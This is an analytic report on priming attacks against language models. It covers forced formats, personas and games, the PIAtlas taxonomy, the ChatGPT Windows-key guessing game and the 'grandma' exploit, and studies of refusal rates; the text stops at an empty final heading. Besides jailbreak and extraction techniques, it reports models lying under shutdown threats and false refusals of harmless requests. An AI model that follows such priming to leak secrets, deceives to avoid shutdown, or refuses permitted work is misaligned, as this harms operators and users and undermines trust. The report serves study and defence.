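# Priming in prompt injection: how fixed answer formats, roles and games are used to extract restricted content

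## What is priming, and what is it used to extract?

Priming is an attack that uses ordinary language to get a language model to reveal something it should withhold, such as a password in its instructions. The attacker fixes the form of the model's answers or the role it plays, either before asking for the information or in the same message. For example, the attacker might tell the model to reply only with a single letter or to answer as a character in a story. Asking without such a constraint is a direct request. Direct requests are the baseline for comparison, because priming matters only when it extracts more than they do.

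### How a model comes to answer or refuse

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and the step repeats. For a prompt x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

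p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token in a reply depends on the prompt and on the reply's earlier tokens. A reply that begins as an apology or a numbered list will probably continue as one.

The prompt usually has several authors. In a customer-service chatbot, for example, the developer writes a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. The user's messages follow, and the software may also paste in documents, web pages or emails. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection from the University of Southern California, write the whole prompt as ⟨s, u, d⟩, for system prompt, user message and data. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

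Learning to predict text is not enough to make a model follow some instructions and decline others, so its developer trains it further to do both. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal, or a false refusal if the request was harmless. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other reply, and does so only when the refusal is more probable than the other replies it could give.

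Instructions have no special status either. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can separate commands from data so strictly that the database engine never runs data as a command. A language model receives both in one stream and predicts the next token from all of it. Training and markers can add a distinction between instructions and data, but the underlying technology has none, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

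Model makers instead rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* puts a "Chain of Command" at the core of the company's rulebook for model behaviour. OpenAI's own instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Such a ranking is called an instruction hierarchy, and makers train their models to follow it.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are easy to confuse, partly because priming is used for both. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to act against the trusted instructions of its application or user. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate gets approved by hiding a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. Security people call this an indirect injection, since the candidate never talks to the model. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and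 types into the chat window. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse.

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by what the attack overrides. They sort the text and rules that govern a model into tiers of authority. The maker's hard rules and safety training are at the top, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message. Web pages, uploaded files and tool outputs have no authority. An injection makes text from a lower tier override an instruction from a higher tier, other than the top one, while a jailbreak targets the top tier. If there is no system prompt or user instruction to override, the attack is not an injection, however it is worded.

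A shop's chatbot might have a system prompt that contains a discount code and an order to keep it secret. A user who tells the bot to reply only with true or false, and then asks about the code, is priming it for an injection. Revealing the code would break the shop's rule but would not conflict with the model's safety training. For a jailbreak, Damianakis and Psounis give the example of the "grandma" exploit, in which the user has the model play a grandmother who tells stories containing the forbidden material. If the model has no system prompt, there is no application rule to break. One attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak, as when a persona makes a homework helper leave its subject and explain something dangerous.

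### What attackers try to extract

Restricted content is of three kinds, and the differences between them decide what a successful attack even looks like.

A secret in the model's instructions, like the discount code, is part of the prompt, so the model can copy it exactly without having to recall it. An exact string can also leak in pieces, because its length or first letter narrows the possibilities, and the attacker can check a guess by trying the code at the checkout. Application builders treat this as a separate danger. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the list of risks kept by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community of security specialists. The list's 2026 edition has an entry for "hidden context exposure", separate from the disclosure of sensitive information in general. This entry used to be called "system prompt leakage", and the new name covers any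 hidden text that an attacker can read back.

Unlike a system prompt, which is in the model's input, sensitive text memorised in training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Windows product keys that ChatGPT gave out during a guessing game are an example. A model may recall such a string imperfectly or produce one that only looks right, and an attacker with nothing to compare it with cannot tell. So a "yes" from the model is weaker evidence about memorised text than about its system prompt.

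Attackers also use priming to extract knowledge that the maker has trained the model not to give, such as how to build a weapon. Unlike a secret string, this knowledge can leak to varying degrees. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that models that complied with their attack sometimes gave only very general or incorrect information. The models they attacked, Llama 2 and Vicuna, are now outdated, and current models could reveal far more, but counting how often a model complies still doesn't measure how much useful help it gave.

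According to Damianakis and Psounis, the 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST lists the same goals separately, as prompt extraction, training-data extraction and jailbreaking. Getting a secret out of a system prompt is normally an injection. The main safeguard for memorised text and dangerous knowledge is usually the developer's training of the model, so extracting them is normally a jailbreak, unless the application's own rules also forbid the disclosure.

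### Six parts of an injected text

An attacker with room for 50 tokens has something like 10²⁵⁰ texts to choose from, too many to test one by one. In the PIAtlas taxonomy, published in October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis try to organize these texts by how they are built. They leave aside what the attacker asks for, how the text reaches the model and how the attacker found the wording.

The scheme starts from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its existing instructions, weighs the reasons given for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses a form for the response. Damianakis and Psounis offer these six decisions as a description of behaviour and do not suggest that a model contains six matching components. Each decision depends on a different part of the injected text, and an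 attacker can change any one part while keeping the request the same. The running example is an email assistant that encounters a request to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address.

| Part of the text | PIAtlas class | What an attacker might add to the email request |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | An order to disregard earlier instructions |
| Its apparent source | Structural spoofing | A label that imitates a system message |
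| Its legibility | Obfuscation | A code or cipher in place of plain words |
| The reason to comply | Social engineering | A claim to be the system administrator |
| The situation | Scenario framing | A new identity for the model, as an AI without rules |
| The form of the response | Output coercion | A compliant first word for the reply |

Scenario framing and output coercion together make up priming.

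In output coercion, the attacker constrains the model's reply. One technique is the required opening, which dictates the reply's first words. A related technique dictates what the model's reasoning must contain before the reply starts. In another variant, the reply must begin with a refusal and then answer anyway, so any evaluation that recognises refusals by their opening words would misclassify it. A second technique bans refusing, or bans the apologies, warnings, hedges and requests for confirmation that tend to accompany a refusal. The third is the forced format, which requires the whole reply to take a set form, such as one word or one table, with no room for a refusal. PIAtlas also classifies requests for only a fragment of the material, or for an altered version of it, as output coercion.

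Damianakis and Psounis name three properties of models that would explain why priming works: training gives them habits of format, they generate text token by token, and declining is separable from completing the task, so a reply that has got past the point of refusal tends to continue. This mechanism is an untested assumption in the taxonomy, whose labels come only from the text of attacks.

Scenario framing changes the situation in which the model evaluates a request. A persona gives the model a different identity. A simulation has it act as another system, such as a computer terminal or a sandbox where nothing has consequences. Fiction, hypotheticals and settings in another era change the world and its rules. A game changes the model's task so that it wins by complying. Safety training teaches a model how to behave as an assistant, and these frames replace the assistant's situation with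 a different one.

Some techniques resemble priming but belong to other categories. A user who claims to be a doctor is using social engineering, while one who tells the model to be a doctor is giving it a persona. Similarly, a real-world purpose offered as a reason to comply is social engineering, while a fictional purpose is a scenario frame. Forging an earlier assistant message is structural spoofing, while dictating what the assistant says next is output coercion. These categories apply to pieces of text, so a single attack can fall into several. For example, a guessing game in which the model may answer only yes or no is both a scenario frame and a forced format.

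Damianakis and Psounis call their choice of six classes a heuristic. They checked it against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies and label schemes. They placed 779 of the categories in at least one class and judged that the other 709 describe something other than construction. None required a seventh class. This is decent evidence for the scheme, though they designed it and also did the sorting. They concede that social engineering and scenario framing could reasonably be merged, and they would merge any two classes if models turned out to handle both in one decision.

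The classes are at least usable. A language model labelled thousands of attack texts, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing its answers. Their agreement, measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques. So people and software can tell an order about format from a change of situation, regardless of how the target model processes either one.

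### Other meanings of "priming"

The literature uses "priming" for several other things. In PIAtlas, "response priming" covers only instructions about how the reply, or the reasoning behind it, should begin. Vega and colleagues use the term for an attack in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. Some services offer this as a feature called prefill. In the formula above, prefill sets y₁ and y₂ directly, whereas a required opening only changes x to make certain values of y₁ and y₂ more likely, and the model can disregard it. A required opening needs only a chat window, but prefill, as Vega and colleagues point out, is impossible if a service lets users write only their own messages.

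In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) place priming earlier in the conversation. They found that mildly harmful replies in previous turns made eight models from 2024 and 2025 more likely to produce harmful answers later. "Many-shot priming" is a related term for a long run of invented exchanges in which the assistant complies. PIAtlas classifies these and other forged turns as structural spoofing.

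Several of these uses draw on an analogy with human psychology. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines priming in humans as exposure to one stimulus influencing responses to later ones without conscious intent. Miao and colleagues cite a supermarket study in which shoppers were more likely to choose French wine while accordion music was playing. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Model Weaknesses*, also drew inspiration for attacks from the "Priming Effect". Linguists use a narrower definition, in which a word or sentence structure makes related ones more likely to follow. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) reviews evidence that language models show similar patterns of repetition.

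The analogy with human priming is limited. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that repetition priming reveals different processing in humans, base models (which have learned only to predict text) and instruction-trained models. The accordion music influences shoppers because they do not think about it, whereas an order to answer with one letter is explicit. If such an order lowers refusals, the obvious place to look for the cause is the model's training to follow instructions, which the supermarket study does little to explain.

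### The same constraints in everyday use

Nearly all the techniques in the two priming classes are also normal ways to use a language model. A teacher has it run a quiz with true-or-false answers, a novelist has it speak as a villain, and a company uses a system prompt to make it act as a travel agent. Software that passes a model's output to another program needs that output in a fixed form, because extra text in the wrong place breaks the program. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI's Model Spec calls for exact formats in programmatic use. Some developers enforce the format with constrained decoding, which lets the model produce only tokens that fit it.

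Researchers depend on these constraints too. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models for priming in the psychological sense, uses a second model as the judge. The judge's instructions combine a persona with a forced format for a harmless purpose. They give the judge a name and a role, and require a score from 0 to 100 and at most 50 words of reasoning in strict JSON, a machine-readable format. The PIAtlas labelling used similar constraints. For each of 8,663 attack texts, the model had to choose from a closed list of techniques and quote the words that justified each choice. More than 99.5% of the quotations were verbatim.

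A rule against fixed formats or assigned roles would therefore cause many false refusals and make the models much less useful in software. Filtering for suspicious wording is little better. David C advises caution about any defence that blocks known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly. Priming is also hard to filter because the phrase "answer only yes or no" is harmless by itself. Whether it is part of an attack depends on what the question is about and what the model has been told not to reveal.

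## What did the ChatGPT guessing game extract?

The best-known case of priming is a guessing game in which ChatGPT gave out Windows activation keys. Figueroa described it in *ChatGPT Guessing Game Leads To Users Extracting Free Windows OS Keys*, published on 0DIN's website on 8 July 2025. 0DIN is Mozilla's bug-bounty programme, which takes reports of flaws in AI systems from outsiders, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can be fooled into revealing valid Windows serial keys*. An unnamed researcher had found the method earlier, as Tangermann notes in *Clever Jailbreak Makes ChatGPT Give Away Pirated Windows Activation Keys*, and 0DIN had received it the year before. The game was played with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024 and are far behind current models.

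### The rules and the reveal

The user's first message set up a guessing game in which the model, as host, would think of a string of characters and the user would try to guess it. The model had to take part, could not lie, and could answer only yes or no during the guessing. The string had to be a real Windows 10 key, and if the user gave up, the model had to reveal it at once. The user also disguised some of the words in the message, which PIAtlas would class as obfuscation, so the case is not a pure example of priming.

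In a short conversation, the user asked for a hint, and the model produced the first few characters of a key. The user then guessed wrong, according to TechSpot, and gave up, after which the model wrote out the whole key.

The key came out through the surrender rule, which made disclosure the next move in a game already under way. Figueroa calls this the most critical step. The yes-or-no rule released nothing, since it stopped applying at the surrender and the model had already broken it by giving characters as a hint. It may have made the opening easier to accept, because agreeing to answer yes or no doesn't disclose anything. The demand for real data also mattered, because without it the model could have complied harmlessly by making up a string.

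The hint probably helped too, though Figueroa does not discuss this. Once the first characters of a key are in the conversation, the model is much more likely to produce a memorised key that begins with them.

These causes are guesses, because Figueroa reports no run with any part of the game removed. He writes that the guardrails stopped direct requests, but gives no numbers for those or for the game. He also says that the guardrails sometimes blocked the game, and that restarting the chat or rephrasing often got past them. The reported success may therefore have taken several attempts, so it shows that the attack was possible but gives little evidence of how often it worked. By the time TechSpot covered the story, ChatGPT refused the same prompt and ruled out sharing real keys "whether in a game or not".

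### How secret were the keys?

By Figueroa's account, the game extracted a mix of home, professional and enterprise Windows product keys that people commonly post on public forums. He suggests that their familiarity may have led the model to misjudge how sensitive they were. A simpler possibility is that models easily memorise strings repeated all over the web.

Press coverage made the leak sound worse by reporting that one of the keys belonged to the bank Wells Fargo. The claim appeared in TechSpot, Windows Central's *ChatGPT falls for another Windows license key scam* and TechRadar's *Researcher tricks ChatGPT into revealing security keys*. Figueroa's published report never mentions the bank. TechSpot traces the claim to a remark he made to The Register, a technology news site, and neither TechSpot nor Windows Central explains how he worked out who owned the key. The claim could still be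 true, since a key can belong to a company and still have leaked onto a public forum. But it rests on his word alone, and it does not show that ChatGPT gave out anything that was still secret.

Figueroa was more worried about other kinds of keys, such as API keys, which are passwords for software. Tangermann quotes him warning that an API key could end up in a model's training data if someone uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub by mistake. The Windows keys are weak evidence for this because they were on many forums, so a model had many more chances to memorise them than it would a key uploaded once.

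The guessing game had a forerunner, the "grandma" exploit. In June 2023 a Twitter user called Sid asked ChatGPT to act as his dead grandmother, who would read him Windows keys to help him fall asleep, as TechSpot reported at the time. In an earlier version, the grandmother described her work in a napalm factory. HotHardware's *Here's How To Use ChatGPT To Generate Functional Windows 11 Install Keys* identified Sid's results as generic keys, which let someone install or upgrade Windows for testing but do not activate it, although Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT ‘grandma exploit’ gives users free keys for Windows 11*, called them working licence keys. They probably came from Microsoft's own web pages, according to Infopackets' *Dead Grandparents Overcome AI Content Filters*.

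Earlier in 2023, a YouTuber called Enderman asked ChatGPT for Windows 95 keys and was refused. Tom's Hardware's *YouTuber Tricks ChatGPT Into Generating Windows 95 Keys* describes how he then asked instead for strings that fit a formula, and some of the results were usable. Those keys were neither secret nor memorised. In 2025 people tried the grandmother prompt again, this time for Windows 7 keys, and Windows Central's *ChatGPT falls for a "dead grandma" scam* reported that the results were useless.

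Figueroa writes that the key from the guessing game turned out to be valid, but he does not describe the test. The installer can accept a key that fails to activate Windows, so "valid" may mean only that the installer accepted it.

### Did the model have a key in mind?

Under the rules of the game, the model is supposed to pick a key at the start and remember it until the user gives up, but a chat model normally does neither. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explained why in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, using the example of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. A model in the first role generates each answer to fit its earlier answers, without having selected an object. Each answer narrows the set of objects that are still possible.

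They also describe a way to check this. Suppose the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers, and the user regenerates that reply. Sometimes the model will name a different object that fits just as well. This could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a chatbot could store a choice. The weights are the same for all users and do not change during a chat. The transcript could store the choice, but the user can read it. The software also keeps a cache of intermediate calculations while generating text, but the cache depends only on the weights and the text so far, so it has no record of a separate choice if the model never writes its number down.

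Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned the argument into a proof. Suppose that after a few turns of Hangman the history H fits two words, s and s′, and the player guesses a letter that only s contains. A model that sees nothing except the conversation draws its reply from

π(reply | H, guess)

This distribution is the same whether the hidden word is supposed to be s or s′. The correct replies differ, so the model cannot be reliably right in both cases. Adding randomness does not help, because the random draw would also be the same in both.

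The proof rules out a model freely choosing an answer and keeping it private, but it doesn't rule out a default answer. If a model's weights favoured one word so strongly that it always played as if that were the answer, it could be consistent without storing anything during the game. In the Windows case, the key might have been such a default because it appears all over the web.

### Experiments with guessing games

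Defaults did turn up when Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models, among them GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked about a single number, with 200 separate trials for each of the ten. If a model really picks one number and answers honestly, its chances of saying yes must satisfy

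P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For most models, the sum was close to 0. GPT-4o-mini and two of the three versions of GPT-4o never answered yes. "No" is the more likely answer to any single guess, but because these models gave it every time, each model's answers together ruled out every number.

The third version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, got a good score of 1.085 with a range of 1 to 10, but this was an accident of the range. The sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Most of the model's yeses went to the number 7. When the researchers reduced the randomness of its output, it said yes to 7 in about 90% of trials and the sum came to 0.985. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this behavior from that of a model that had chosen 7 and remembered it.

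Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini think of an object and answer up to 250 yes-or-no questions comparing it with others by size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never completed a game. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of its games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the models not storing a choice of object, but one of their controls weakens that explanation. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind and gave it the correct rankings, it still completed only 27.5% of its games. Many of the contradictions must therefore come from mistakes in the comparisons.

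Consistent answers don't prove that a choice was stored either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a number-guessing game with two kinds of host. One fixed a number at the start, while the other had no number and drew each answer from those that still fitted the earlier guesses and answers. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. Tests that replay the same moment, like the regenerated reply or Huang and colleagues' separate trials, are therefore better evidence of whether a choice was stored than a count of contradictions.

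Still, current products also fail the simpler test. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice. In each game, it said it had picked a five-digit number, and after every guess it had to report how many digits were correct and how many were in the wrong place. It contradicted itself in all five games, between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, only one number fit its first six answers. They guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that only two of the digits were right.

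Each game ended like the Windows game, with the player giving up and asking for the answer. In four games, ChatGPT named a number that contradicted at least four of its earlier replies. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten. Five games in one language on one account are a small sample, but the transcripts are public, so anyone can check the contradictions.

### Models that can take notes

Reasoning models write private text before each answer, so they could record their choice there. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a hidden monologue would solve the problem. This works only if the software keeps the private text for the next turn.

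In Huang and colleagues' number game, the yes-probabilities should have summed to 1, but even reasoning models fell short, with sums of 0.03 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. But the earlier part of the game contained only the instruction and a short acknowledgement, so the models had no recorded choice to refer to.

Baldelli and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a model's private reasoning between turns. They ran 50 games of Hangman per setting with each of four open-weight reasoning models. After four turns, they split the conversation into copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The models passed in 2 to 12% of games when the software deleted their private reasoning after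 each turn, and in 82 to 98% when it kept the reasoning. Short private notes, which take up far less space, worked about as well for the larger models.

A second task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness, was harder. When models kept their reasoning, their success rates ranged from 16 to 82%, so private notes are necessary for this task but not always enough.

These failures suggest that yes-or-no questions are an unreliable way to extract a secret. The largest GPT-OSS model often confirmed several different words at the same point in the same Hangman game. A smaller GPT-OSS model tended to deny every candidate, including the word it had just revealed. A "yes" from such a model is weak evidence because the model has no hidden word to confirm.

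Chat products have usually discarded a model's private reasoning between turns, but Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI now lets developers carry it forward and that newer Claude models keep it by default. When the reasoning is kept, a guessing game may extract a real secret that the model wrote there earlier. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had no private reasoning, so in the Windows game the model chose a key only as it wrote it out, beginning with the hint.

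Having a model write down its choice does not guarantee true answers. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, had models state their chosen object in a separate field of every reply, next to the yes or no. They then copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. In ordinary games the models never denied all the objects. When the instructions threatened shutdown for losing, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, even though their choices were written in the conversation. GPT-4o never did. So even an attacker who knows that a secret exists cannot assume that a forced "no" is true.

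### Extraction or invention

A forced answer is extraction when it depends on restricted content that existed before the question, in the system prompt, the weights or saved reasoning. The model may instead invent an answer to satisfy the demand, and the two look the same in a chat window.

By this standard the Windows key was probably extracted. A Windows 10 key has 25 characters, far too many to guess by luck, so if Figueroa's key was valid, the model almost certainly reproduced it from its training data. But people had already published such keys, and nobody had given the model a key to keep secret during the game. The attack therefore exposed very little that was secret, though it did get past a rule against giving out keys, which is a failure of the safety training.

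Telling the two apart is easier when someone knows the secret in advance. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to hold one particular word each. It checked that the word was there by having each model give hints about it without naming it, and having GPT-4 rate how well 1,000 of the hints matched. An attacker doesn't know the secret, so can't run this check. Repeating the question in fresh chats helps a little, since a real password in the system prompt should come back the same each time and an invented one will often vary. But GPT-4o's tendency to choose the number 7 shows that an invented answer can be stable too. An application builder testing a chatbot can do better by putting the same questions to a copy without the secret, because any answers that stay the same did not come from the secret.

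Forced formats make invention more likely because an order to reply only yes or no rules out "I don't know" as well as a refusal. Models already tend to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams do.

Models also generate explanations that support their guesses. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that GPT-4 began its replies to a set of hard yes-or-no questions with "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time, before any explanation. That word stayed in the context, and the model then justified it even when it was wrong. So asking a model to explain a forced "yes" is a poor way to check whether it was true.

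GPT-4 is old, and newer models often reason before they answer, but later work has found a similar problem inside the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes made up facts to support it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose written reasoning was often sound but whose answer did not follow from it. These findings don't contradict the guessing-game results, because a model can work out an answer early from the text in front of it and still have no way of remembering a number that it never wrote down.

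More reasoning can even lead a model to make up an answer. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the small open model gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a factual question after brief reasoning but grew confident in a wrong answer after reasoning for longer. On a set of such questions, its wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort.

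### Answers that are worth nothing

With dangerous knowledge, a model can also comply and give the attacker nothing of use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found this when they tried to reproduce a published result in which translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, that scores each reply as

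score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings from 0 to 1. A reply with no useful detail therefore scores as badly as a refusal.

The StrongREJECT paper compared its scoring method and several older ones with human ratings of 1,361 replies. The crudest method counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and it overstated the harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. The crudest method's error is a serious problem for research on priming in particular, because a forced format can remove the refusal phrase without adding any information.

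Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks that removed the most refusals tended to make models less competent. They separated ability from willingness by applying 37 jailbreaks to a model with no safety training and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more directly. They made models refuse mathematics and biology questions, whose answers can be checked, and then jailbroke the models. Some methods barely reduced accuracy, while others cut it by up to 92% in mathematics, even though the model had stopped refusing.

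That reassurance mostly no longer holds. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using scientific multiple-choice questions instead of harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Jailbreaks that relied on role-play or injected instructions rather than ciphers reduced the stronger models' performance by only a few percent.

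These figures use the best of ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would, and most of the ten let the model reason before answering. Zhu and colleagues also measured how far a model's score drops on the original questions, without any jailbreak, when it must answer immediately. The score fell by about one percentage point on a test of biological knowledge and by 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require more reasoning. A forced one-word answer may therefore be nearly as good as a long one when the model only has to recall a fact, but much worse when it has to work something out.

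## Does a fixed answer format make a model refuse less?

A fixed answer format often makes a model refuse less, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and in a few models refusals seem to have risen. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who wanted survey answers or labels that software could count, rather than from studies of attacks. They found that requiring such answers changed how often models declined.

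### Opinion surveys

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six open-weight models (three versions of Llama 2 and three Mistral models) 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. Every question had lettered options, and only the strictness of the instructions varied. The loosest instruction was to select one option. A stricter one asked for a single letter and nothing else, another asked for a letter at the start of the reply, and the fourth included a sample answer to copy. The researchers ran each question ten times with the options in a different order. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to answer or picked an option labelled "Refused".

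Stricter instructions generally led to fewer refusals, and five of the six models refused most under the loosest instruction. The exception was the smallest Llama 2, which also had the highest refusal rate, at 51.4%. It refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a standard knowledge test, even though the instructions asked for only a single letter. A strict format instruction therefore does not always prevent a refusal.

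*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire of 62 political propositions, with four degrees of agreement and disagreement and no neutral option. When the prompt didn't order the models to choose, a version of Llama 2 picked exactly one option for 6.5% of the propositions and a Mistral model did so for 75.8%. Three of the four GPT models never picked exactly one, and the fourth did so once. When the researchers added orders to choose, both versions of GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer at least 80.6% of the time, and one Mistral model always did.

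The two versions of GPT-4 hardly changed and still gave few or no valid answers. Llama 2 obeyed plain orders to choose, but stopped obeying when the researchers added threats about what would happen to the user if it didn't choose. The PIAtlas taxonomy classes reasons to comply, such as threats, as social engineering, so the Llama 2 result is more about pressure than format.

For these questions, forcing a choice mainly removed balanced answers rather than refusals. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies that models gave when they were not forced to choose. In 95, the model stressed that it could not have opinions, but in 63 it went on to give arguments for both sides, and in 22 for one side. Only six were outright refusals.

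Forcing a choice also changed the models' answers. On about a third of the 62 propositions (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for a Mistral model), the models mostly agreed when forced to choose an option but mostly disagreed when they had to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. No proposition moved the other way. An attacker who forces a choice may get a different answer from the one the model would have written freely.

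### Labelling harmless texts

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared three answer formats in 16 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models were asked to judge whether a text was polite, whether it was offensive, or whether one sentence followed from another. The free format let them answer as they liked, the label-only format asked for just the label, and the must-choose format also required them to pick one. Each format had three wordings. All the requests were harmless, so every refusal was a false refusal.

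The main experiment also used personas, with each prompt asking how a certain kind of person, such as a Muslim or a woman, would label the text. On average, models refused 14.7% of these requests for the offensiveness task, 5.6% for the politeness task and 1.4% for the sentence-logic task. Only the two Llama 2 models refused more than 0.2% of the sentence-logic requests. The table gives the rates for the other two tasks, averaged over all formats.

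| Model | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.7% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 11.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
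| Gemma 7B | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.7% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Several models refused most often in the free format. On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of the time in that format, Qwen1.5 32B 52.0% and Gemma 2 9B 39.7%. Their average refusal rates over all three formats are far lower. The researchers used each format about equally often, so the rate for the two fixed formats together must have been about 8% for Llama 3 8B and below 1% for the other two models. If that is right, fixing the format almost eliminated refusals in Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B.

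The same calculation gives the opposite result for Llama 2. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues name both versions among the models that refused most in the free format, at 60.9% and 74.3%. But these rates are below the models' own averages in the table, so the fixed formats must have raised refusal rates, to about 84% for the smaller model and 94% for the larger one. On the sentence-logic task, the format made little difference to any model.

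The apparent drop in the other models may be partly a counting error. The researchers counted refusals by matching the opening words of each reply, and their list of refusal phrases included "No," with a comma. Two of the three free wordings were phrased as yes-or-no questions, asking whether a certain person would classify the text as one thing or another, so a model that answered "No," could be counted as refusing. The third free wording was phrased as a statement, and it cut the odds of a refusal by about 81% compared with the first. That is about as much as the six fixed-format wordings, which cut them by 77 to 86%.

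Adding a persona, by contrast, made models refuse more. On the offensiveness task, it raised the refusal rate by 12 to 17 percentage points in Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B. The last two almost never refused without a persona, so a fixed format could barely lower that rate. Refusal rates also varied by persona. Averaged over models and tasks, the rate was 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person.

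These results provide little evidence about personas used as attacks. An attacker gives the model a character who would willingly answer, whereas these prompts had the model predict how a member of some group would judge a text, which can look like a request for a stereotype.

The choice of model affected refusals more than the task, the persona or the wording did. Newer models mostly refused less in any format. Llama's refusal rate on the offensiveness task fell from 87.4% to 0.1% within two generations, and the Qwen2.5 models almost never refused. Gemma's second generation, however, refused more than its first. Users want a refusal rate near zero on harmless tasks, and at that rate there are almost no refusals for a fixed format to reduce.

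### Questions that a model should decline

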